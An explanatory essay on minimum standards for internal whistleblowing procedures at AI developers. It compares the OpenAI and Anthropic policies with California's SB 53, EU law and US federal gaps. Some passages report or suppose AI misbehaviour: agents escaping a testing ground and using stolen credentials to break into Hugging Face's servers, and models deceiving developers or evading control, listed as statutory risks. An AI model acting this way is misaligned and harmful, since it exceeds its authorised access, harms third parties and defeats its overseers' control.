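# Internal whistleblowing procedures at AI developers: what a minimum standard should contain

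## What an internal reporting procedure is and why AI developers need one

An internal reporting procedure, or whistleblowing policy, is a written set of rules for what happens when someone tells an organisation that something inside it is wrong. The rules specify who may report, what they may report, who receives the report, what the recipient must do, and how the organisation protects the person who reported. Large companies in most industries have one, usually written with fraud, bribery and harassment in mind.

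Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have another use for such rules because their employees may find that a model behaves dangerously, that a colleague skipped a test before a launch, or that the company has departed from its safety framework. A safety framework is a company's published commitments on managing severe risks. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Both companies have also published a procedure for reporting such concerns.

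### The basic terms

An internal report is a concern that someone submits through a channel the company has designated, and the company must respond to it. The company has no such obligation when a researcher merely complains over lunch about a rushed evaluation. An external report goes to a regulator, prosecutor, legislature or other body outside the company.

A reporting person is anyone who raises a concern under the procedure, whether employee, contractor or outsider. Companies differ in whom they include. OpenAI's current Raising Concerns Policy (2026) covers employees, agents, interns and anyone else who provides services to the company. Where European law requires, it also covers former employees, job applicants, shareholders and suppliers.

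People report misconduct and safety concerns. Misconduct is a suspected breach of law or company policy by an identifiable person or team. A safety concern is a belief that a model, test or decision could cause harm, whether or not anyone broke a rule. For example, an engineer who falsifies a test result commits misconduct, but if the team ran the test as planned and it could never have detected the danger, that is a safety concern, even if nobody is to blame.

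Good faith means a reasonable belief that the concern is true, even if it proves mistaken. An engineer who dislikes her manager can still report him in good faith, because the term has little to do with motive. OpenAI requires only a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention, and it withdraws protection only from people who know their report is false or misleading. The first version of its policy (OpenAI, 2024) stated that protection held even if the concern later proved unsubstantiated.

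Retaliation is any adverse treatment, from dismissal to quiet exclusion, that someone suffers because they raised a concern. OpenAI's definition includes demotion, reduced responsibilities and deliberate isolation, and leaves out "honest feedback or performance management". Most arguments about retaliation are over the cause of the treatment, with the employer giving some other reason for it. There was such a dispute after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

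Confidential reports differ from anonymous ones, though people often confuse the two. The recipient of a confidential report knows who wrote it and must not reveal the name, while the recipient of an anonymous report doesn't know who wrote it. Confidentiality therefore depends on the recipient, and everyone else who has to be told the name during an investigation, keeping it secret. Anonymity depends on the reporting software and on what the report contains, since a detailed account of a meeting that six people attended may identify its author even if the software hides the author's name.

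Anonymity also prevents an investigator from questioning the reporting person face to face, and the company from checking afterwards how her manager has treated her. Two-way messaging solves part of this problem. OpenAI's Compliance team can question a reporting person through an anonymous channel, the Integrity Line, without learning who she is, and the company says it has no access to metadata that would identify her.

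### What an AI employee can lose

Most employees in the United States work at will, which means their employer may dismiss them at any time and for any reason the law does not forbid. It is unlawful to fire someone for making a legally protected disclosure, but generally lawful to fire her because a manager no longer trusts her judgment. An employee who believes her employer gave the second reason to hide the first usually has to bring evidence of it.

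AI developers pay their staff partly in equity (shares or similar claims on the company's value), which vests, or becomes the employee's own, in instalments over several years. Employees who lose their jobs usually forfeit their unvested equity at once. The sums can be very large. The newsletter Platformer observed in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that OpenAI staff already stood to hold equity worth millions of dollars during the company's leadership crisis in November 2023.

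A dismissal that needs no stated cause can also wipe out several years of expected pay. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (December 2025) made this point about OpenAI, where most staff work at will, and doubted that a general policy would reassure them enough to speak. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, says in its assessment *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that internal policies create no enforceable rights unless the employer explicitly says they do and does not disclaim those rights in the employment contract. AIWI also advises insiders to check their equity agreements for clawback clauses, which let a company take back what an employee has already received.

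### Why developers depend on their own staff

A model can do harm before it is released to the public. Developers first train it, test it and use it internally, and Transformer noted that potentially catastrophic risks could emerge in that period. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) had escaped from a testing ground. The Associated Press reported that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. OpenAI's role came to light without a whistleblower, so the incident is much stronger evidence that danger can arise during testing than that a report would have stopped it.

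Few outsiders can see into this stage. Developers have only recently begun to admit embedded assessors, outside researchers who get access inside a company to check its safety claims. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

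Anthropic openly relies on staff to help check its public risk reports. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Reports, the company's periodic assessments of the dangers its models pose, while the public gets a redacted version. Anthropic must commission a full external review when a report covers a model above a set capability threshold and the redactions are significant. The company points out that employees who have read the original can raise concerns if they think the public version leaves out too much. This is a sensible check, provided the employees feel able to object.

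Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), a Romanian summary of Reuters' reporting, describes security concerns that OpenAI employees raised for years. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the concerns had reached executives and the board. Staff worried that too many people could read internal documentation, and sources said that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access. One source said that in August 2026 the company moved about a quarter of its production-systems engineers to security work. If the account is right, employees told the right people about the problem but did not get a timely response.

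Some dangerous conduct is legal. OpenAI's examples of safety concerns include gaps in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), weak safeguards against known risks, and new risks from new capabilities. In most places, a developer can have all of these problems without breaking the law, but whistleblower statutes mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. California has narrowed this gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which the governor signed in September 2025. AIWI warns that some safety concerns may still fall outside every statute, especially in other states. For an employee with such a concern, the company's own procedure may be the only formal way to report it.

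Some people who advise whistleblowers would rather they avoided internal channels. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't measure the risk of reporting internally, because if nearly everyone who reports starts with the employer, nearly all the retaliation cases will start there too. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, raises an objection that is harder to answer, which is that a company's lawyers must act in the company's interest, even against an employee who confides in them. This is a strong argument against letting the legal department run the procedure, but a much weaker one against having a procedure at all.

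Executives worry that staff will release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. When OpenAI (2026) announced its revised policy, it said that employees may raise concerns but that confidentiality agreements still forbid them to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. A working internal channel also helps the company here, because employees can use it to raise concerns that involve trade secrets.

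### The Right to Warn letter

The demand for better procedures became public on June 4, 2024, with an open letter from thirteen current and former employees of AI developers. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that so long as governments did not oversee these companies effectively, insiders were among the few people who could hold them to account, and that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing it. They asked developers to commit to four things:

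1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former employees may also raise concerns with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
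4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the fourth request, the signatories accept that employees should use an adequate anonymous process first once one exists, but want them to remain free to go to the public until then. A developer that wants its staff to keep information confidential therefore has a reason to build a channel they will trust. The first request covers only vested benefits, so it would protect what an employee has already earned, but she could still lose her unvested equity if the developer dismissed her.

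Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, then at Google DeepMind and previously at Anthropic. All four signatories still at OpenAI signed anonymously. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

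Platformer found the letter short on detail. The accompanying press coverage included only one specific complaint. Kokotajlo said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. The signatories said their agreements forbade them to say more. An outsider in 2024 could not tell whether they had little to reveal or were not free to reveal more, which is a fair illustration of why they wanted an independent body to hear such claims.

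### The two published policies

OpenAI had opened its Integrity Line in April 2024, two months before the letter. It published its Raising Concerns Policy that October, after a public row over the restrictive agreements it had asked departing staff to sign. On January 12, 2026, it replaced the original 3-page policy with a 13-page version. It is a general whistleblowing policy that covers accounting fraud and harassment as well as unsafe models. OpenAI does not appear to have revised it since. Diario TI's *OpenAI despide a tres empleados y alega manejo indebido de información sensible* (2026), a Spanish-language news report of October 5, still cited the January text as the company's policy.

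Anthropic published its RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy in December 2025. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, welcomed the move as one that no regulator or scandal had forced, though California had enacted SB 53 a few months earlier. The policy is narrower than OpenAI's and covers suspected breaches of the RSP. AIWI notes that Anthropic deals with other misconduct in policies it had not made public, so those policies may contain rules that the published one lacks.

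Anthropic revised the policy internally in February 2026 and posted the new version on March 24. According to the change log in Anthropic (2026), the revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to inquire informally about possible violations. The log runs to May 26 and shows no further revision of the policy, but the RSP went from version 3.0 in February to version 3.3 in May. The two documents need to be read together because the RSP contains further commitments on how Anthropic handles reports of noncompliance.

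### Three tests

An internal reporting procedure should be easy to use under pressure. Someone with a concern may be reading it for the first time two days before a launch, with a manager who wants the launch to go ahead and several years of equity at stake. If she needs a lawyer to tell her whether the rules cover her, she may well not report her concern.

An internal reporting procedure should treat reporting as routine. If the form is designed for fraud, an employee who only wants a second look at a weak evaluation has to name a suspect, and colleagues who might have helped her start to defend themselves.

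One test of a reporting procedure is whether its structure makes retaliation difficult. Both companies prohibit retaliation, but an at-will employee can use that prohibition only after she has lost her job, and she must then argue about the company's motives. Structural protections apply before a dismissal. For example, a company could require someone outside an employee's management chain to approve her dismissal if she has recently made a report.

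Doing well on one test can make a procedure do worse on another. Raising a concern in an ordinary launch meeting is a very routine way to report it, but it may leave no record. Without a record, an employee will struggle to show that she reported anything before her manager began treating her worse.

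## What the law already requires of the internal channel

A large AI developer with staff in both California and the European Union must run an internal reporting channel. Most of the legal minimum comes from California's SB 53, which was written for AI developers, and the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, which applies to employers in almost every industry. US federal law adds very little.

### California's SB 53

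SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial archive copy of the full text, shows that the law adds a chapter to each of two state codes. The transparency chapter requires developers to report serious incidents and the larger ones to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The whistleblower chapter is in the Labor Code.

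The whistleblower chapter applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must tell the employees the chapter covers about their rights, and may not retaliate against them or use contracts to silence them. Only large frontier developers must also provide an internal reporting channel. A start-up that trains such a model with investors' money but has little revenue might therefore have to tell its staff about their rights without having to provide a channel.

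The law protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the transparency chapter.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of the following:

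- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An employee can report such a danger even if nobody has broken a law, but the threshold is high. A chatbot that encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves could injure hundreds of people over a year and still not qualify, because the injuries would not come from a single incident and the conduct would probably not fit the list.

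The right to report a breach of the transparency chapter extends to breaches of a large developer's own framework, because the chapter requires the developer to comply with it. If a developer promises in its framework to run a certain test before every launch and then skips it, the developer has broken California law. An employee who reports the skipped test doesn't have to show that anyone was in danger. However, the developer writes the framework, so it can reduce what employees may report by promising less. The compliance requirement also doesn't cover promises made only in a blog post or a separate voluntary policy.

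The statute requires a large developer to offer a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. Every month, the developer must tell the person who made the report how the investigation is going and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. In practice, the monthly updates require two-way anonymous messaging like that offered by OpenAI's Integrity Line.

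The company can give notice of these rights either by keeping a notice on display in every workplace, with an equivalent for new and remote staff, or by writing to each covered employee once a year and getting an acknowledgement from all of them. I think the yearly letter's only advantage that should matter to a drafter is that it leaves proof that people received it.

The statute leaves out much that a drafter needs. It sets no deadline for acknowledging a report or finishing an investigation, and it doesn't require an impartial investigator. A manager could in principle investigate a complaint about his own launch, although a court might not consider that process reasonable. A quarterly report to directors is also too slow to affect a launch two days away.

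Enforcement depends mostly on employees. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation for breaches of the transparency duties, but the whistleblower chapter sets no fine for a company that fails to provide a channel. It lets an employee sue, allows the court to award attorney's fees if she wins, and shifts much of the burden of proof to the employer.

The ban on retaliation also depends on whom a covered employee tells. It applies when she reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A human resources investigator may be neither her superior nor a covered employee, so a report to that investigator may not be protected. A careful company would either choose recipients who clearly fit the list or promise the same protection for reports to anyone who staffs the channel.

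### Who counts as a covered employee

SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injury or damage after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and a loss of control that injures or kills someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

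The statute clearly covers a researcher who tests whether a model can help make a pathogen, and most likely covers an engineer who guards the weights. Coverage is much less clear for a product manager who attends launch meetings, or for a data engineer who notices that someone has switched off a monitoring system. The statute doesn't specify whether "responsible" refers to a person's job description or to the work she actually does. It directs courts to interpret the act liberally, which should help an employee in a borderline job if she ends up in court, but is less helpful when she is deciding whether to report.

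Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, still protects employees outside the definition when they report illegal conduct. SB 53 expressly preserves their right to use it to report breaches of either new chapter. The data engineer would therefore be protected if she reported that the company had skipped a test it promised in its framework, but not if she reported a lawful decision that she thought could kill thousands of people. The company would also not have to give her an anonymous channel.

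Even if specialists are better judges of catastrophic risk, that is a poor reason to define narrowly who may send reports, because specialists can assess reports sent by others. A narrow definition also weakens anonymity. If only forty people may use the channel, the company knows that one of them wrote any report it receives. A company can avoid both problems by opening the channel to everyone who works for it.

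### The EU Directive and the AI Act

An EU directive requires member states to pass laws, so an employee's rights come from the national statute. In their guide to the Whistleblowing Directive for a website on the AI Act, Koivula and Koch found that every member state had adopted such a law by July 2025. They also cite a 2024 report in which the European Commission found that several countries needed to improve their laws, including the protection against retaliation.

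Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), every private legal entity with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel. The company can run it or pay an outside firm to do so. Whoever runs it must:

- keep the identity of the reporting person, and of anyone the report mentions, from unauthorised staff;
- acknowledge the report within seven days;
- designate an impartial person or department to follow up and stay in contact with the reporting person;
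- give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement;
- explain clearly how to report to the authorities instead.

Under the EU rule, feedback means telling the reporting person what the company has done or plans to do, and why. The company doesn't have to solve the problem within three months, so an investigation can lawfully continue after that. The California rule requires earlier and more frequent updates, but doesn't require the company to give reasons.

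The Directive doesn't define "impartial". It would be hard to call the manager whose decision is in dispute impartial, but a company could argue that its legal department is, despite the department's duty to act in the company's interest. A written procedure should therefore name the person who will handle a report and a replacement in case that person has a conflict of interest.

Companies must also keep a record of every report, including those made by phone or in person. SB 53 has no equivalent rule for internal reports.

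The right to report anonymously is weaker in the EU than in California. Each member state decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports, though the Directive protects someone who reports anonymously and suffers retaliation after her employer identifies her. A developer that wants one channel for both places will have to accept anonymous reports in both.

The Directive protects many more people than SB 53. It covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, trainees, people who work for contractors and suppliers, former staff, job applicants, and colleagues who help someone report. But a company only has to open its internal channel to its own workers, and can choose whether to open it to the others. A contractor who is legally protected when reporting internally may therefore have no designated channel to use.

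The Directive covers only reports about breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety, data protection and network security. A breach can be an unlawful act, or one that defeats the purpose of a rule while obeying its wording. A dangerous decision that neither breaks such a rule nor defeats its purpose falls outside the Directive.

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends the Directive to reports of violations of the Act (DATUREX, *Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons*, 2024). According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission's view was that protection for such reports would not apply automatically until August 2, 2026. AIWI argued in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the Directive already covered the Act because the Act was a product safety law. The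 disagreement now matters only to people who reported before that date in August.

Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a general-purpose model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity, which would violate Article 55 of the AI Act. A developer doesn't need a second channel for such a report, but it should add the Act to the subjects its existing channel accepts. Koivula and Koch are unsure whether the protection extends to risks that arise only when a company uses a model internally. That is a serious gap because outsiders can see so little of internal use.

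The working relationship also has to fall under EU law. According to Koivula and Koch, this includes someone who works in the EU on a foreign contract and someone who works abroad on an EU contract. An ordinary employee in California is not covered. AIWI notes that she may still write to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, but EU law would not protect her from retaliation if she did.

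### The gap in US federal law

The leading federal case on internal reports is *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2018. A property company fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he told senior management that he suspected violations of securities law. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, and the Court ruled against him unanimously. The Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so its ban on retaliation didn't cover Somers, who had told only his employer.

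The ruling gives employees a reason to bypass the internal channel, or at least to write to the SEC on the same day. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 does protect internal reports, but mainly reports of fraud and securities violations at publicly traded companies. Employees have 180 days to file a complaint under it, compared with six years or more under Dodd-Frank, and they can't recover the double back pay that Dodd-Frank allows.

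Neither law is about safety. An AI researcher could use them if her company had misled investors about a danger, but she would have to present her safety concern as a securities matter. If she merely tells her manager that a model is dangerous, no general federal law bars the company from firing her for it.

Six senators from both parties introduced a bill now before Congress, the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), on May 15, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an AI security vulnerability or an AI violation. An AI security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone, such as a foreign entity, steal or acquire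 AI technology. An AI violation is a breach of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety.

As introduced, the bill also protects reports to a supervisor or to a colleague with the authority to investigate. For AI companies, this would close the gap that *Digital Realty* exposed. The bill has no minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so it would cover many dangers that SB 53 doesn't. This broader coverage comes with some vagueness, since an employee and her employer may honestly disagree about whether the company responded "appropriately", but she would need only a reasonable belief that it hadn't. The bill prohibits retaliation but doesn't require companies to set up a channel, so it would supplement the California and EU rules rather than replace them.

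In late September 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's main sponsor, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block by objecting. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on November 5. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Other states and the threat of federal override

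New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and appears to contain no equivalent of the whistleblower chapter in California's SB 53. The omission matters less because section 740 of the New York Labor Law already protects people who tell a supervisor about a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the practice is legal. Section 740 also covers former employees and individual independent contractors. It therefore protects contractors at AI companies better than SB 53 does.

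Illinois also has a general Whistleblower Act, which since 2025 has protected employees who tell a supervisor about a substantial and specific danger. That protection applies regardless of what the state's frontier law, SB 315, adds. Neither state's general whistleblower law requires a company to run an anonymous channel.

Congress could override some of these state rules. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported that the draft included its own whistleblower provisions. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. But states would have kept their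 labor protections, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

SB 53 falls on both sides of that line. Its whistleblower chapter is in the Labor Code and might survive as a labor protection. But if federal law displaced the transparency chapter, employees would have the right to report only catastrophic dangers, and no longer breaches of that chapter, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

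The draft's safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors introduced on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By December 1, Trahan was reworking the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. For now, SB 53 applies in full, and a company writing a procedure should not count on Congress to relax that law.

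### One report in three places

Suppose a developer decides to run its newest model inside the company with less monitoring than before, because the monitoring slows research. No law forbids this, and the company's framework permits it. Two people believe the model could escape the company's control and cause a disaster: a safety researcher whose job is to assess that risk, and an independent contractor who maintains the monitoring software. Each tells the head of safety. A month later, the company fires the researcher and ends the contractor's contract for doing so.

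| Where they work | Safety researcher | Independent contractor |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 protects her if she reasonably believes that the danger meets its catastrophic threshold | SB 53 does not protect her |
| Texas | No statute clearly protects her | No statute clearly protects her |
| Ireland | National law protects her if she reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is in danger | National law protects her on the same condition |

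In California, the researcher's protection depends on how large a disaster she feared. If she thought the model might cause $200 million in damage without injuring anyone, SB 53 would not protect her. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees, so the contractor would have to argue that the company treated her as an employee in practice, and also show that she was responsible for managing the risk. Section 1102.5 would not protect either of them, because nobody broke the law.

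Texas's Whistleblower Act covers only public employees. Texas courts let a private employee sue if her employer fired her solely for refusing to commit a crime, but nobody asked these two to commit one. The researcher could try to rely on SB 53 if her employer has its headquarters in California. She would probably struggle, since courts generally presume that California's employment laws don't govern work in other states. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give both women a claim if they could show they reasonably believed that the company had failed to respond to a specific danger.

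Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014 lets workers, including contractors, report a danger to any individual's health or safety as a wrongdoing, whether or not it is illegal. Irish law, rather than the EU minimum, therefore protects both women. In a member state that had only copied the Directive, they would have to argue that the decision defeated the purpose of an EU rule, and the doubt about internal use would make that difficult under the AI Act.

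All six people could be working on the same model and reading the same safety policy. A company can open its channel to all of them, as OpenAI's policy does for anyone who provides services to it, but access doesn't give the Texan or the Californian contractor a right to sue. They would have that right only if the company wrote the protection into their contracts.

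## Making the channel usable under pressure

A company that promises protection to everyone who works on its models can still receive no reports if people can't find the form or think nobody will read it. Most people seem willing to try their employer first. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), 75% of the successful whistleblower cases at the SEC in 2021 began with an internal report. AIWI also found that in six AI cases where the whistleblower's name is public, people tried internal channels before going outside. Neither finding shows how often internal reporting works, since someone whose employer fixes the problem rarely goes on to the SEC or the press.

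### Learning that the channel exists

An employee should know about the channel before she needs it. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a page from its campaign for published whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers. A large share of them didn't know about their company's internal reporting system or didn't understand it. AIWI also found that employees suspected a report would achieve nothing, or would make their working lives harder. One said of the procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". At least one former insider claimed that managers were automatically told when someone took training on internal whistleblowing. If that is true, an employee at that company could attract suspicion just by learning the rules.

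This evidence is thin. AIWI doesn't report how many people it interviewed or how it chose them, and people who distrust their employer are probably more likely to talk to a group that supports whistleblowers. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal from the same campaign, repeats the quotations, so it adds no independent support. The interviews also took place before Anthropic published its policy and before SB 53 required developers to notify covered employees of their rights, so awareness may have improved since.

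Outsiders will struggle to do much better. Transformer reported that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI ran a campaign asking the company's employees whether they supported internal channels. The companies could run an anonymous staff survey in a week.

Employees may also know about the channel but not trust it enough to use it. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 warned that their dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues, while OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). Whichever side is right, an episode like that may deter employees from using the channel.

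Employees who ask how to report a concern risk revealing that they have one. A company can remove that risk by training everyone when they join and once a year after that, so attendance doesn't show who has a concern. It should also publish the policy, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, so that people can read it at home on their own devices. The notice that SB 53 requires is a weaker substitute because the company has to send it only to covered employees.

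### Finding it in a hurry

Before Anthropic made its policy public, an employee tried the reporting process and described the attempt in an online discussion. The employee remembered that a mechanism existed but had forgotten the name of its internal short link, and found it by searching the links that began with "rsp-". It led to a two-page policy, which linked to an outside reporting platform that people could also reach from a personal device. The employee stopped at the empty text box to avoid filing a nuisance report, then added alternative names for the link so that the next person would find it faster.

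That was a calm test by someone who trusted the company and was interested enough in the policy to discuss it in public, but who still could not remember what the link was called. The same employee expected to raise a real concern in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging program, although an informal message may not count as a report. A company shouldn't rely on staff remembering the link. It can put the link on the launch checklist, in the template for test results and in the program that staff use to log incidents, where people are likely to be looking when they notice a problem.

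An employee who finds the policy then has to choose a route. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists seven places to report suspected misconduct, including a manager, HR and the legal department. For safety concerns, OpenAI prefers ordinary discussion but also offers the Compliance team and the Integrity Line, which is managed by Compliance and takes spoken or written reports. An employee can use either at any time without having to show that she tried her manager first, which is useful if her concern is about her manager.

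Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision moved towards reporting options that take less effort. The revised policy offers an email address and a third-party hotline, and the company plans to add a Slack workflow, a short form in the program employees already use all day. I think this was the right direction, because someone who would never log in to a hotline over a doubtful test result might well fill in three boxes in Slack.

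Email and Slack are convenient, but they normally identify the sender, and the employer controls both systems, so an administrator may be able to read a message that its author thought only one person would see. These routes suit people who are ready to give their names. Each should show employees, before they start typing, a line of plain text stating who can read the report and whether it identifies them.

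Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, a public page last updated on July 23, 2026, lists a different set of channels: an emergency alerting system for incidents that involve potentially harmful uses of Anthropic's services, a forum for general safety concerns, and an anonymous channel for suspected violations of the RSP. The anonymous channel is presumably the hotline. A single page listing every channel would spare employees from having to work out how the lists in the two documents correspond.

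### Deciding whether the channel is for her

OpenAI's policy covers contractors, but under a footnote, members of its extended workforce, who work for OpenAI but are employed by another firm, should report to that firm first unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The firm then passes the concern on to OpenAI "as appropriate".

For many complaints this is sensible. If two guards from the same security firm have a fight, the firm should deal with it. But suppose a contractor notices that the software that flags dangerous requests to a model has stopped recording them. She can't tell whether an OpenAI employee switched it off, so she doesn't know whether the concern involves one. OpenAI doesn't define an emergency either. If she goes to her agency to be safe, she reveals her name to a firm that depends on OpenAI for business, and the agency decides whether OpenAI hears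 about the problem.

The footnote is in the policy's section on misconduct, so it probably doesn't apply to safety concerns. A contractor in a hurry is unlikely to work that out. OpenAI could fix this by adding one sentence that tells contractors to bring any concern about a model, a test or a safeguard straight to the company.

OpenAI extends its policy to former employees only where European law requires it. A researcher who resigned from a job in Ireland is covered, while a colleague who resigned from the same team in San Francisco appears not to be. Yet the second researcher may know as much about what went wrong, and the company loses nothing by reading her report.

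Anthropic wrote its policy specifically for employees and board members, but it encourages others to report as well. AIWI thought that research partners and outside testing organisations could also use the channel, but found their exact position unclear, along with that of the extended workforce. Someone whose contract is at stake can't tell from this encouragement whether the promise of no retaliation applies to her. She can't tell from having access to the platform either, because the one that the Anthropic employee tried would have accepted a report from someone who had already left, whatever protection the policy offered that person.

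An employee may also be unsure which reporting rules cover her concern. Anthropic, for example, has two safety frameworks: the RSP, which it describes as voluntary, and the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53. The anonymous channel is for violations of the RSP, but the right to report under SB 53 applies most clearly to the compliance framework. An employee who discovers a skipped test would have to check whether the RSP, the compliance framework or both require it. Anthropic may accept reports about the compliance framework under an unpublished policy, but she would have to find that policy first.

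Anthropic's provision for informal questions about possible violations helps with this if someone answers quickly. A simpler solution is to accept any safety concern from anyone through the same form and let the recipient decide which rules apply. The recipient has more time than the engineer and can be trained for the job.

### Choosing between a named and an anonymous report

Companies should expect about half of their reports to be anonymous. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) analyses 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. The share was 71% for web reports, 50% for phone reports and only 3% for reports received in other ways, such as by email or in conversation. The anonymous share was similar, at 56%, in Safecall (2026), which covers a different hotline service.

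The data are mixed on whether anonymity is becoming more common. Keating, of the employment law firm Littler, expects it to keep increasing, and the article that reports his view cites data from another company, Ethico, showing a 5% drop in the number of people who identified themselves. At NAVEX's median organisation, however, the anonymous share has stayed between 54% and 56% since 2022.

NAVEX sells hotlines, and AIWI named it as the supplier of Anthropic's anonymous reporting tool in December 2025. Its data come from its own customers, led by retail and health care, and nearly half of the reports concern workplace conduct such as discrimination or incivility. The headline figure is therefore a weak guide to how an AI researcher would report a faulty test. NAVEX's breakdown by subject is a little more relevant. Across all reports, 43% of those about incivility were anonymous, compared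 with 18% of those about product quality and safety and 7% of those about imminent threats. People seem much more willing to put their names to a report about a danger than to one about a rude colleague, although a few large organisations could account for these figures.

Anonymous reports are harder to act on. At the median organisation, investigators confirmed half of the named reports they could resolve, but only about a third of the anonymous ones. People with weaker evidence may be more inclined to hide their names, so this gap doesn't show that anonymity itself makes reports less accurate. But investigators also have trouble getting answers from anonymous reporters. At the median organisation, reporters returned at least once to only 31% of anonymous reports, so any questions investigators asked about the rest went unread.

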